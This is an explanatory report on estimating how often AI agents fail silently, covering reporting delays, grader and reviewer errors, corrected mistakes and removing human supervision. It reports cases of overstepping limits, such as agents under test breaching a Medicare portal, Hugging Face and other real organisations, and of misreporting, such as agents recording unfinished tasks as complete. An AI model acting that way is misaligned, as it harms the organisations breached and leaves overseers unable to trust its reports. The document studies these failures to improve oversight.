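| Reported it | 5 | 2% to 11% |

The last interval is too wide to estimate total failures from the number of complaints, but it is narrow enough to conclude that a lack of complaints doesn't mean the agent succeeded. Even at the interval's upper end, users would leave 89% of failures unreported. The operator can use the other two rows to decide what to change. Here half of the users never opened the result, so a clearer summary of what the agent did might help more than a new report button.

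The row on recognition is the weakest part. Some users won't answer, and those who do may be more attentive than the rest. The question may also prompt people to look again and remember having had doubts. The operator can check the answers against what users did at the time, such as repeating the request or changing the booking by hand.

Planting known errors can make this row more precise. Consenting users would occasionally receive a draft with an error, such as the wrong date, and the software would hold the booking until it had corrected the draft. Only the draft's text would be altered, much as Anthropic changed only the text of a request. If users recognized the same 20% of 400 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 16% and 24%. If the rate were similar for the planted errors and the 100 natural failures, the operator could repeat the planted test after each update and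 do the full review only when the users or tasks change.

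## How long failures stay hidden

The share of failures that users have reported depends on when the operator counts. Some failures surface within minutes, but a bookkeeping mistake may stay hidden until the year-end accounts close. If nearly all reports arrive within days, an operator can more or less trust last month's record, but if many take months, the latest months look better than earlier ones even when the agent has not changed. The evidence on these delays comes from one detailed study of a single system and a few incidents with published dates.

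### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Wu studied a personal-assistant system that runs on one Mac and sends its owner digests and analyses through messaging apps. Its 22 incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. In each, something failed silently for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator looked normal. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure takes 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

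In one incident, an agent saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name the system reserved for control instructions. Whenever that file contained any text, the model's instructions were to answer with a short code if nothing needed its attention, and another component deleted the code from outgoing messages. The owner got no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

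In the 60-day incident, backups failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to an external disk. It also blocked the team's investigative tools, which returned empty results that the team's software recorded as normal. The team ruled out six explanations before it found the cause in the operating system's log. Wu elsewhere describes this as a 60-day investigation, so people evidently knew for part of that time that the backups were failing. The upper end of the range may therefore measure how long it took to explain a failure rather than to notice it.

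Wu sorts the incidents by the mechanism that kept them hidden:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live environment behaves differently from the test environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program expected each line of a model's answer in a fixed position, and the model sometimes left one out |
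| An error message disappears or loses its cause on the way | 5 | A digest failed for two days with a general "Bad Gateway" error, when a free usage quota had run out |
| A model or script turns an error into plausible text | 4 | The false report of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face |
| Somebody skips an operating step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

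The false report began with a single malformed character:

1. A nightly job asked a model to extract noteworthy signals from about 290 notes, so that a later model call could look for themes across them.
2. Some text scraped from the web contained a malformed character. The program broke off while writing its request, and the server rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
3. The job's logging function wrote that message to the same output channel as the extracted signals, and the script saved everything on the channel as signals.
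4. The later call therefore received a collection of "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" messages. The model looked for a theme in them, as its instructions required, and produced the crisis report that the owner received.

The team added several safeguards, but the most important was a very small change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

Wu estimates that people reading the output caught about 70% of these failures, yet 16 of 24 incidents in Wu's later count left nothing in the output for an automatic reader to catch. Part of the explanation is that people can notice when something is missing. An owner who expects an analysis every morning will wonder where it is if it doesn't arrive, but a program that checks delivered text has nothing to check.

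The owner also set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the output as a user would. By the same reasoning as for proof tests, a recognisable failure should then stay hidden for half a week on average.

Wu concludes that how long a failure stays hidden depends on its mechanism, not on the complexity of the code. Failures stayed hidden longest where no test ran, such as in operating-system permissions and in the monitoring of the monitors. This is plausible but partly circular, because the group that stayed hidden longest includes failures of the diagnostic tools themselves. Nobody outside the team checked how the failures were grouped.

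The range of delays also can't be taken as typical of agents. The system started running in early March and the study closed on 11 June, so no failure in the collection could have stayed hidden for much more than three months. A failure that began at the end of May could be included only if somebody found and explained it within about two weeks.

Wu calls the delays "right-censored", but strictly they are right-truncated, because nobody knows how many failures were still undetected when the study ended. With right-censored data, the analyst knows which cases are still open and how long each has lasted, as when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive. Truncation is harder to correct.

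### Incidents with known dates

Three other cases have published dates for both the failure and its discovery. Two involved models under test and one a deployed service.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that the model was experimental and not intended for release. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old test and training runs, after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

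The attack on Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to breaches of three real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes software faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. Users noticed the problem first, and the company's regular evaluations had missed it.

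| Case | Failures began | Company found or began investigating them | Those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (under test) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 11 September |
| Three breached organisations (under test) | April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, for the two reached |
| Worse answers from Claude (deployed) | 5 August 2025 | Late August | Early August |

The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI recorded the incident internally within 54 days, but took another 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. The agency read the email a day later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the breach happened.

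Both sets of breaches were discovered because somebody searched for them. The earliest breach in Anthropic's tests stayed hidden for 12 to 16 weeks, but the delay depended mostly on when the company searched. A search in May would have found it within weeks, and without the attack on Hugging Face it might still be unknown. A record compiled at the start of July would have shown no breaches at either company. Delays may differ for deployed agents. Their users can complain, but their operators may not keep such complete logs or be free to read them.

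In the deployed case, users' complaints reached Anthropic quickly, but the company took weeks to recognise what they meant. At first it couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, so some early complaints may have been unrelated to it. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, and a routine change on 29 August made the first one much more common. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

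### Correcting for reports that have not arrived

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with recent cases of a disease, and manufacturers have it with recent warranty claims. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) explains that counts of cases by the date symptoms began are too low for recent days because some people who are already ill are not yet in the data. Estimating the missing cases is called nowcasting. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) applies nowcasting to insurance claims and points to uses in epidemiology and reliability engineering.

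The simplest correction divides each period's count by the share of its reports that should have arrived by now:

corrected count = reports so far ÷ share of reports expected by now

In the invented record, the 200 user reports come from three months with equal numbers of failures. Each month will eventually produce 100 reports, of which 40 arrive in the month of the failure, 30 in the next month, 20 in the one after and 10 later still. At the end of the quarter, the operator has these:

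| Month of failure (invented record) | Same month | One month later | Two months later | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | – | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| Third | 40 | – | – | 40 | 40% | 100 |

The raw counts fall from 90 to 40, and an operator might conclude that the agent had become more than twice as reliable. The drop is due entirely to the delay between a failure and its report. Correcting for that delay gives 100 failures for each of the three months, which raises the total from 200 to 300.

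*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) calls this arrangement a reporting triangle, and nowcasting estimates the counts missing from its empty corner. The estimate is least certain for the latest month, which is usually the one the operator most wants to know about. That month's 40 reports could as easily have been 34 or 46, which would make the corrected count 85 or 115.

Users will eventually report 300 of the failures and never report the other 3,700. To estimate total failures, the operator has to divide the number of reports by the reporting probability for the same date. The 5% used so far applies at the end of the quarter, and it will rise to 7.5% once the late reports are in. Both 200 ÷ 0.05 and 300 ÷ 0.075 give 4,000 failures, but dividing the corrected 300 by the old 5% would give 6,000, which is too high.

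Adjusting for late reports can reverse a trend. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) applies such a correction to a database of cyber incidents at US companies. These incidents may take years to become public. The hotel company Marriott, for example, had a major incident in 2014 that nobody reported until 2018. The raw counts fell after 2016, but the corrected counts rose.

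The method was tested by predicting how many incidents the database would contain a year later. Predictions made at the end of 2017 were too low for the more recent months. Those made at the end of 2018 were mostly too high, although they came close for the latest months. The corrected trend also agreed better with what insurers reported, but the size of the correction was clearly uncertain.

### Why the delay curve is too short

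The correction requires a delay curve, which gives the share of reports that arrive within each length of time. In the invented record, estimating this curve from the 200 reports already received makes reports seem to arrive faster than they do. Of those reports, 120 arrived in the month of the failure, 60 a month later and 20 two months later, which gives shares of 60% in the first month and 90% by the end of the second. The true shares are 40% and 70%.

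The error arises because a recent failure can be in the data only if its report came quickly. A failure from the third month whose report will take two months is missing, and its long delay is missing with it. Sangari and Dallal remove this bias by comparing each delay only with periods old enough to have shown it:

share with a given delay = reports with that delay ÷ corrected count for all periods old enough to show it

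The calculation starts with the longest delay, two months. Only the first month of the invented record is old enough to include reports that took that long, and they make up 20 of its 90 reports, or 22%. The other 78% arrive sooner, so the second month's corrected count is 70 ÷ 0.78, or about 90. Repeating the step for one-month delays shows that 44% of reports arrive sooner than that, so the third month's corrected count is 40 ÷ 0.44, also about 90.

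| Delay curve used on the invented record | First month | Second month | Third month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90 | 70 | 40 | 200 |
| Curve from the reports in hand | 90 | 78 | 67 | about 235 |
| Curve corrected for the age of each month | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| True curve | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The better curve removes the false improvement, but its total is still 30 reports short. No month is old enough to show reports that take three months or more to arrive, so the estimate includes none. Any estimate of delays from Wu's incidents would have the same gap, because the slowest failures had not yet surfaced.

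A longer record helps, because an operator with a year of data would see that a tenth of the reports arrive after the third month. But there may always be slower reports, and the operator can't tell from the data how many. Sangari and Dallal fitted smooth curves that continue past the longest observed delay. Many of the curves fit the observed delays about equally well but differed greatly in the share of reports they placed beyond the longest one, so Sangari and Dallal had to add assumptions, including a penalty on delays of more than ten years. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* instead sets a maximum delay, which has to be long enough to include all the likely delays. A maximum is easier to justify for a disease than for an agent that drafts ten-year contracts, because infections tend to be detected within weeks.

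Delays can also change over time. In the cyber data, the companies discovered 8% to 18% of incidents almost at once. The average reporting delay for these incidents was under 60 days until early 2016, then rose to around 140 days by early 2018. A delay curve based on the earlier years would have overstated the share of these incidents already reported, and so would have corrected too little for the unreported ones.

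Deliberate searches, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, also distort the curve. They add old failures all at once, with delays that depend on the date of the search. An operator who treated these as ordinary late reports would expect a similar number for every later month. It is better to count them separately and base the curve only on failures that surfaced in the usual way.

### When the agent changes before its failures appear

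Companies may update an agent every few weeks, which can be too soon for its failures to have surfaced. If the operator of the invented agent released a new version each month, 60% of the reports about each version would arrive after it had been replaced.

A fairer comparison counts the failures reported within the same length of time after each version's release. In the invented record, 40 of each month's failures were reported before the month ended, so if each month had its own version, the three would look equally reliable, and no delay curve would be needed. But counting only the first month leaves out failures that take longer to be reported, and those may be the ones that changed between versions.

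An update can change how long failures take to be reported. Suppose earlier versions each drew 100 reports in total, 40 of them in the first month. If a new version's mistakes are harder to notice, it might have only 20 reports after a month but still end with 100. Dividing 20 by the old 40% would give an estimated total of 50, and the operator would wrongly believe that failures had halved. Past versions can at least indicate how far to trust the estimate. If the share arriving in the first month has ranged from 30% to 50% across earlier updates, 40 first-month reports imply an eventual total between 80 and 133.

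Small declines in performance are also hard to detect in time. An update that raised the invented agent's failure rate from 4% to 4.8% would add about 267 failures a month. Reports in the first month would rise from 40 to 48, which could easily happen by chance. By the time there were enough reports to show a real increase, the operator might have released several more versions, any of which could be the cause. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different machines. It knew complaints had increased but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

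An update may also expose an older fault. One of the 2025 faults was in software that selects each next word of an answer. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a different symptom and unintentionally hid this fault too. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and the older fault began to affect answers. Even a long record of the earlier version would not have predicted these failures, because the workaround had prevented them. In the system Wu studied, a fix for one silent failure caused another, in which twenty scripts stopped partway without an error.

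A clean record for a new version becomes more informative as it ages. Suppose a version runs 33,333 sessions in a month and no user complains. If users eventually report 7.5% of failures, and 40% of those reports arrive by the end of the month, only 3% of failures would have been reported by then. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (33,333 × 0.03), or 0.3%. If there are still no complaints once all the late reports should have arrived, the bound falls to 0.12%. The operator has to wait for this lower bound, and can apply it to the current version only if the updates since then have changed little.

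Searching stored sessions can reveal failures sooner than waiting for reports. Anthropic's review of test runs covered several months at once and found breaches by three models. All three went through the same search, so the findings did not depend on how long each model had been accumulating reports. However, the review looked mainly for models that had reached the internet from sealed test environments, so it provides little evidence about other failures. It also depended on the company having kept the transcripts.

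Expert reviewers can also miss failures if they read sessions too soon, because a wrong invoice may look correct until the client disputes it. An operator can measure this effect by having experts check the same random sessions twice. If 500 sessions from the invented record contained 16 recognisable failures after a week and 20 after three months, a fifth of the known failures would have been latent at the first check. With so few failures, the 95% interval for that share would be about 8% to 42%. Repeating the second check on a few hundred sessions from each version would show whether the latent share was growing, though every result would arrive three months late.

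## What counts as a failure when labels are missing or errors are put right

An expert's verdict on a session depends on the evidence available, the rule applied, and how long after the session the expert reviews it. Two teams can calculate different failure rates for the same agent and both be right, because one relied on software tests and the other checked the customer's bank statement, or because only one counted mistakes that somebody fixed in time.

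### Four sources of ground truth

Ground truth is the verdict that an operator treats as correct when measuring a detector. Each of the usual sources has blind spots:

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Whether the result behaves as the test's author specified | Anything the author left out, such as security |
| Final state of the booking, file or account | Whether the action really took place | What the user meant, and forbidden steps along the way |
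| Expert judgement | Quality, context and, if the expert asks the user, intent | Small errors in long logs, and facts outside the log |
| Later events, such as refunds and reversed work | Consequences that nobody foresaw | Harm that nobody notices or that hasn't surfaced yet |

The agent's own account of its work is not on the list. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) tried a grader that read only a coding agent's account, not the code, and the grader's scores clustered near the maximum. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined nine agent benchmarks. One gave fabricated output the same score as correct output, 0.98, though most of the nine compared results with real values.

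Reviewers need an order of priority when they have several kinds of evidence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks the state of the website first, followed by screenshots, the results of individual actions, the agent's final answer and its working notes. The notes could never override what the website showed, because agents sometimes recorded a task as nearly complete when they had missed a click or left a form unsaved.

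A check of the final state can still pass a bad session. An agent may book a hotel for the right nights but pay with a card the user had told it not to use.

### Patches that passed their tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws that software tests had missed. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise one or more language models into an agent. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Some tasks were to rewrite insecure code securely, and others were to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. The 1,050 runs produced 1,030 valid traces.

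Each patch, or code change, went through four checks:

1. The code had to be valid Python.
2. It had to pass the available functional tests.
3. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, had to find nothing serious.
4. A scoring formula had to find no risky combination, such as outside input reaching a command that the computer will run.

A patch counted as a possible silent failure if it passed the first two checks but failed either of the others. One researcher read all 252 of these patches and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

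In one example, the agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from outside input, which let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. Among the 170 confirmed failures, agents had left out a necessary protection in 82, added one that an attacker could get around in 36, and introduced a new weakness in 52. The researchers rated 22 as critical. Some frameworks used a second model as a reviewer, but it rarely flagged the flaw.

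The 170 failures are 16.5% of the traces, but that percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents fail silently. The team chose its later tasks to fill gaps in its list of failure types, and nobody read the patches that the security checks had cleared. The failures were also clustered, with 107 of them coming from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same kind of weakness.

Even within the study, the total depends on what counts as a failure. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had made a relevant but incomplete attempt at a defence. Excluding these lowers the count to 131, or 12.7% of the traces. A second researcher independently classified 35 of the flagged patches and agreed with the first in 30 cases about whether the patch was a failure.

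### Graders that reject correct work

Automatic graders also mark successful runs as failures. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on imitations of real websites. Gan and colleagues had people reread every run by a GPT-5.5-based agent that the benchmark's grader had marked as a failure. In each of four configurations, the agent had completed between 9 and 14 of the "failed" tasks, often giving the right answer in a format that the grader didn't accept. The largest correction raised successes from 43 to 57, which lowered the failure rate from 74% to 65%.

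Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 23 of the failure verdicts wrong (15.3%, interval 10% to 22%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task. In the other seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The type of check made a difference. The benchmark that relied most on matching text wrongly marked five of 23 runs as failures, while one that looked up specific database records did so for none of 24. The second result is encouraging for checks on the state of the world, but 24 runs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 12%.

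Graders that follow strict rules can still make mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) used a grader that gave identical results every time it ran, but a later audit found that the grader had rejected 46 correct answers because their wording was not on its list of accepted answers. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research by agents, the automatic checks also wrongly failed nine of 168 runs, and finding those nine took time and specialist knowledge.

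Graders like these would distort a failure count much more when failures are rare. The WebArena-Lite grader rejected between 16% and 25% of the runs that had succeeded. Even at the lower figure, it would wrongly fail about 14,900 of the 96,000 sound sessions in the invented record. If it also caught all 4,000 real failures, the apparent failure rate would be about 19%, compared with a true rate of 4%.

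Both of these audits covered only recorded failures, so their corrections could only lower the failure rate, while Bai and colleagues could only raise it because they read only patches that had passed the tests. To correct the rate without bias, an operator has to check a random sample of both passes and failures.

### How far expert reviewers agree

The usual way to deal with bad graders is to use experts, who agree with each other most of the time. Three specialists who reviewed 25 traces for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of their labels. Two annotators in *AlphaDiana* (2026) agreed on 85% of 347 decisions about the errors in agent traces.

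High agreement between reviewers can be mostly due to chance. In one check for *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers decided whether to accept draft annotations of software faults. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but each accepted about 97% of the drafts, and two people accepting drafts at random at that rate would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59. Agreement also rises when reviewers can see a suggested answer. The reviewer for *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of 90 traces confirmed them all in a single step.

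People agree less about difficult cases and about how serious an error is. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people review 104 runs, including every run on which two AI judges had disagreed. The groups gave the same verdict on 86% of them. One group judged the benchmark wrong on 20% of the runs and the other on 13.5%, so the grader's measured error rate depended on who checked it. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, two researchers agreed in 92% of cases on whether a problem had been resolved, but in only 71% on how much damage it had done.

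How many errors reviewers find also depends on the evidence they can see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one AI judge found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Two reviewers can agree and still both miss a failure, which was also a limit of the double reading of 80 coffee-ordering conversations. To detect such misses, researchers need sessions already known to have failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had two annotators, a person and a language model, look for the mistake in each of 30 failed runs. One answered "no mistake" for 11 of the runs (37%) and the other for seven (23%). They rarely saw mistakes that weren't there, marking one in only one of 20 readings of decoy runs. Finding the step where a run went wrong is a different task from judging its outcome, so these shares are only a rough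 guide to how many failures reviewers miss.

A better display may not help people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

If the reviewers of the invented record miss 30% of failures and raise no false alarms, they will find about 14 failures in 500 random sessions instead of 20, and will estimate a failure rate of 2.8% instead of the true 4%. Reviewing more sessions would narrow the interval around 2.8% without moving it towards 4%.

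Correcting the judge's count with these reviewers' labels gives the same wrong answer. The judge marks 2,400 real failures, but if the reviewers' misses were unrelated to the judge's, they would recognise only 1,680 of them. They would count the 720 real failures they missed as false alarms by the judge, so its specificity would appear to be 97.3% instead of 98%. With that specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula also returns 2.8%.

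### Errors put right before the session ends

Even reviewers who see everything have to decide how to count mistakes that somebody fixed. The agent may fix its own mistake, for example by trying another command when one fails, or the user may edit the result or tell the agent to fix it. Either way, the mistake is a corrected error if the fix comes before the session ends. If somebody reverses the work later, the session is a failure because it ended with a wrong outcome.

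The line between a corrected error and a failure can be arbitrary. If a user spots a wrong date and asks for a change in the same conversation, the error counts as corrected, but if the user opens a new conversation the next morning to ask, the first session counts as a failure. An operator who closes sessions after an hour of silence will therefore record more failures than one who closes them after a day, even if the agent and its users behave the same way.

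Some retries don't involve a mistake. *ROSS* (2026), a method for training models on their own earlier runs, treats a reasonable attempt that finds nothing as sound, but still counts a confirmed error if the agent later succeeds. By this rule, an agent that finds a file in the second folder it searches has made no error, but one that deletes the wrong folder has, even if it restores the folder. A sensible test for estimating a failure rate is whether the session would have failed if nobody had corrected the mistake.

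Conversation logs probably understate the share of corrections that developers make themselves, because they don't show repairs a developer makes without telling the agent. Most of the visible resolutions that Tang and colleagues found came after the developer objected. Of the 1,504 cases, the agent corrected itself without an objection in 3% and the developer took over in 5.5%. Takeovers were most common, at 13%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse.

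*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents stop or change course when the evidence for the next step of a data analysis is invalid. Experts read the final reports from 32 cases in which an agent had gone wrong at such a point. In 17 cases, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a ruled-out action. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid result or replaced it with an acceptable one. The failure count would therefore be 32 if it included every error in the traces, but 17 if it included only bad reports.

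One of the runs labelled for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) came from a collection of failures but had a correct final answer and only a procedural fault. The study kept the run in the records but left it out of the outcome statistics.

### Code that developers keep, discard or dispute

For coding agents, researchers can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who have agreed to publish them. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 software repositories. Tang and colleagues used an earlier version as one of their two sources, so the two studies partly overlap.

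Among the sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to saved code, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit, meaning the developer saved them to the project's history. Agents rewrote about 8% of the lines, and developers deleted about 30%. The survival rate was 44.3% in the April version of the dataset, which had 205 repositories. Agents may have improved since then, but the mix of projects and agents also changed.

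Developers may delete code that contains no mistake, for example when they ask for two designs and keep one, or drop a feature that worked. Some deleted code also returns in another form. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that four had reappeared with few changes and another four had some similarity to the committed code. The other 92 had been discarded, but the check did not establish why.

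A surviving line is not necessarily correct either. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% when agent and developer shared the writing. Yet a security scanner found about three times as many new weaknesses per line in the commits written almost entirely by agents. Developers in those sessions may have kept more code because they checked less of it. The measure also stops at the commit, so a line removed a week later still counts as surviving.

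SWE-chat also records pushback, which occurs after about 46% of prompts in sessions with Claude Code. A language model sorts each message into one of four classes:

| Class | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes the requirements |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work |
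| No pushback | Asks a question or moves on to the next step |

The 46% combines the first three classes, so it isn't an error rate. A developer who says the agent edited the wrong file and one who decides to skip the tests after all would both count as making a correction. The sorting is also unreliable. Two people agreed on the class of 89% of 90 messages, but the model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human label on 67% of 100 messages, or 79% when it only had to decide whether there was any pushback.

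The worst sessions may be missing from the dataset, because if a developer abandons everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the session isn't included. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned this way and were scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

### Whether to count corrected errors

Suppose that 6,000 of the 96,000 sound sessions in the invented record contained a mistake that would have caused a failure if nobody had corrected it. The failure rate is 4% if the operator counts only the 4,000 failures, and 10% if it also counts the 6,000 corrected sessions.

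Whether corrected errors count as failures also changes the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that 1,000 of its 1,920 false alarms were sessions with a corrected error. If corrected errors count, those 1,000 flags are correct, and the judge has found 3,400 of 10,000 failures. Its sensitivity falls from 60% to 34% and its specificity rises from 98% to 99%, although its verdicts are the same. An operator who combined the 34% with the 98% in the Rogan–Gladen formula would get an estimate of about 7%, which is wrong under either rule.

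The case for excluding corrected errors is that the 4% measures the errors that had effects outside the agent's work. A customer whose booking is right doesn't care that the agent first chose the wrong date. Counting corrected errors can also penalise an agent for checking its work, since one that finds and repairs its mistakes would have a higher rate than one that makes the same initial mistakes and never looks for them. The 10% also depends on how many repairs the log records, so better logging would make the agent seem worse.

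Supporters of counting corrected errors reply that each one is a near miss, and that the next may get through. The records of emergency diesel generators include recoverable failures for a similar reason. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low level of damage in their data as evidence that agents are safe, because developers were there to deal with the mistakes. Of the 1,372 episodes that damaged code or systems, only 11 were hard to reverse. But when people worked from the command line, 8% of the damaging episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 2% in code editors.

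An operator can publish both rates, but should also say who made the corrections. The 10% rate makes an agent that repairs its own mistakes look as dependent on help as one whose users repair them, and the 4% rate doesn't show the difference at all.

### When supervision is withdrawn

That difference matters most when an operator relies on a good record to remove the people who helped to produce it. Users who switch a coding agent to full auto-approval make the same kind of change on a smaller scale. Suppose the operator of the invented agent stops all human checking during sessions. Mistakes that the agent used to repair by itself are still repaired, while those that people used to repair become failures:

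| Corrected sessions in the invented record that people had put right | Failure rate with supervision | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 6,000 | 4% | 4.6% |
| 3,000 of 6,000 | 4% | 7% |
| 5,400 of 6,000 | 4% | 9.4% |

All three agents have the same record under either counting rule. The first would be nearly as safe without supervision, but the third would fail more than twice as often.

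These figures are rough. The agent might eventually have found some of the mistakes that people corrected first, which would lower the unsupervised rate. Edits missing from the log would raise it. The operator may also give the agent different tasks once nobody is supervising it.

Withdrawing supervision can make the record look better, because people who no longer follow the agent's work notice fewer failures. In the second row of the table, failures rise from 4,000 to 7,000. If the chance that a user reports a failure also falls from 5% to 2%, user reports drop from 200 to 140. An operator who watched only the reports would conclude that the agent had coped well without supervision.

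It is safer to measure the unsupervised failure rate before removing the supervisors. In a random sample of sessions, the agent could finish its work without help while the software held back any payment, booking or message until an expert had checked it. If the true unsupervised rate were 7%, about 35 of 500 such sessions would fail, and the 95% interval of 5.1% to 9.6% would be enough to show that the 4% no longer applied. The method suits work that can wait a few hours, such as paying invoices, but is much harder to use for live conversations, where the customer needs an answer before an expert could check it.
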